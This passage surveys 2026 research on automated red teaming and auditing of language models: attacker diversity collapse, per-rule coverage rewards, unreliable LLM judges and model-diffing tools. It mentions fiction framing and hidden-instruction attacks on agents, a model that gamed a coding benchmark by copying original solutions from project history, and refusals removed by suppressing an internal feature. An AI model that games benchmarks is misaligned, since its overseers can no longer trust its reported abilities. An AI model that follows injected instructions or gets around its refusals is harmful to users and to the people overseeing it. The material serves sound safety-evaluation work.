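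Part of the measured drop in diversity came from the attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, diversity fell by 28–32%. Attacks that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end, although one run ended with a fairly even mix of four tactics. The success rate rose steadily during training, so a red team that tracked only that rate would have missed the loss of diversity.

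In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava examined whether attackers lose diversity because the defender learns to refuse most kinds of attack, leaving only a few that work. The attacker also lost diversity against a defender that never changed, and it did so sooner. Halfway through training, the attacker facing the fixed defender had kept 50% of its original diversity, compared with 89% for the one facing a defender that was still learning. By the end, both had kept slightly more than half.

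The reward is a more likely cause. In the first round, successful attacks were already more alike than attacks in general, so rewarding only success favoured a narrower set. In the last few rounds against the learning defender, 83–88% of attacks began with the same four words. Late in training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for those with other openings. Training had therefore mostly eliminated attacks that worked nearly as well, and an audit using the rest would largely repeat a single test. This explanation is tentative, because Tava ran each setting only once and did not try a different reward.

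### Rewarding coverage

Developers can reward a red-teaming model for varied attacks as well as successful ones, but this does not always work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that in one experiment, a diversity term made successful attacks more varied. It also raised the success rate outside the training domain and lowered it slightly within that domain. With a different target model and settings, the same term made training collapse.

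A red team can also work through a published list of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) did this in *AutoPI* for instructions hidden in content that AI agents read. Against one model, their method succeeded with more than 90% of the listed techniques, while other methods succeeded with at most 65%. However, they used the same list to guide their method and to measure its coverage.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, rewarded a red-teaming model (the auditor) for each different rule it got another model to break. The target, a 30-billion-parameter model, acted as a flight-booking assistant with 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars. The 4-billion-parameter auditor played the customer and saw only the conversation. It earned full credit the first time the assistant broke a given rule in a conversation, half credit the second time and none after that. The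 reward also encouraged realistic messages, progress through the booking process and violations of rules the assistant had rarely broken. The table gives results from 50 conversations with each auditor. All the trained auditors used GRPO.

| Auditor | Rules broken at least once (of 20) | Violations per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 1 | 28 |
| Untrained 30-billion-parameter model | 7 | 620 |
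| Trained, with reduced credit for repeats | 11 | 1,914 |
| Trained, with the full reward | 12 | 1,176 |

The auditor that produced the most violations did not cover the most rules, so a violation count can be misleading in the same way as a success rate.

The judge, a language model that assessed four of the rules, also reported some of these violations by mistake. It agreed with human reviewers on only 40% of 208 cases. During training, the number of violations it reported for one rule rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed check confirmed none of them. After replacing the judge with fixed checks, Mishra and colleagues found that the best of the trained auditors covered 11 rules and the untrained auditor still covered 7.

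A general reward for diversity worked less well than credit for each rule. With an algorithm designed to preserve variety, the auditor covered seven rules when any violation earned a reward, and nine with the *PROBE* reward, which credits each rule. Varied prompts therefore do not guarantee coverage of the behaviours that matter to an auditor. But crediting each rule requires a list of rules, so it cannot directly reward finding a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

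The advantage of training is also less clear than it looks in the table. An untrained 30-billion-parameter model that played a cooperative customer covered 12 rules, one more than the best trained auditor, because it completed more bookings. With the trained auditors, more than 90% of the assistant's actions were searches, so the conversations rarely reached the later stages where many of the remaining rules apply. A simulated user that completes ordinary tasks may therefore find failures that a more adversarial one does not reach.

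Human auditors can also get ideas from a model. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), suggestions from an AI agent led individual auditors to cover more categories and attack strategies, but also influenced where they looked. The paper leaves open whether auditors who repeatedly see such suggestions become more alike in what they test. If they do, the group could cover less even though each auditor covers more.

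### Comparing model versions

An auditor who cannot guess what a new model might do wrong can compare it with an earlier one. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind built an agent that does this with prompts it writes itself. It runs for up to ten rounds, sampling up to five replies per prompt from both models in each round, and then reports any consistent differences.

Low entropy makes such differences easier to confirm. When the agent asked for a fast way to compute Fibonacci numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used one algorithm and Gemini 3 Pro another. If both models had chosen between the two at random, the chance that one would pick the same algorithm five times and the other would pick the alternative five times would be only 0.2%. The agent also found mode collapse in stories about a brave member of some profession. Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias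 Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the character's sex and name.

The researchers also tested the agent on differences they had planted. When the change was subtle, such as replies about 10% longer, the agent almost always did better than one that saw only one model. It rarely reported differences between identical models. However, it was better at identifying what had changed than under what conditions the change appeared. In one example, a model switched to British spelling only when the prompt contained spelling mistakes. None of the agent's 50 starting prompts contained any, and it reported an unrelated difference instead.

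Comparing two models still requires varied prompts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used 1,000 prompts from real users and had a language model describe how two models' replies differed. They found undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, including a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% in the share of replies with tables. They also detected harmful advice from a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although this difference appeared on only 3.4% of new prompts.

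Both teams missed the intended behaviour of another test model, a version of Gemma 2 trained to assume the user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption never appeared in the replies to their prompts, few of which were likely to elicit it. The Google DeepMind agent could have written more suitable prompts, but it reported more obvious side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers. The team attributed the miss to the test model's many side effects, but real fine-tuning also changes many things at once.

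Comparing replies is no better than ordinary sampling at finding very rare behaviours, and it cannot reveal a flaw that both versions share. It works best when an auditor already has a large set of records to search. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) summarises the actions of AI agents, groups similar ones and highlights those that are unusually common for one model or task. A person then decides whether the highlighted actions matter. The tool highlighted unusual actions by the model MiniMax-M2.5, which led the researchers to a previously unknown flaw in a coding benchmark. The model had been copying the original solutions from each project's history, and its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% after the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw.

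In three tests, a person checking actions in the tool's suggested order would have reached the first confirmed case of misbehaviour within about four actions on average, 6 to 23 times sooner than by checking at random. These behaviours were not extremely rare, though, and made up 2% of the model's actions in one test.

An auditor with the weights can compare two models' internal features instead of their replies. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method that works even for models with different architectures. One of the features it found appeared only in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model stopped refusing. But a single comparison can flag thousands of features, and perhaps only a small fraction matter. Anthropic had not yet applied the method to frontier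 models. An auditor would still need suitable prompts to learn how each flagged feature affects the model's replies.
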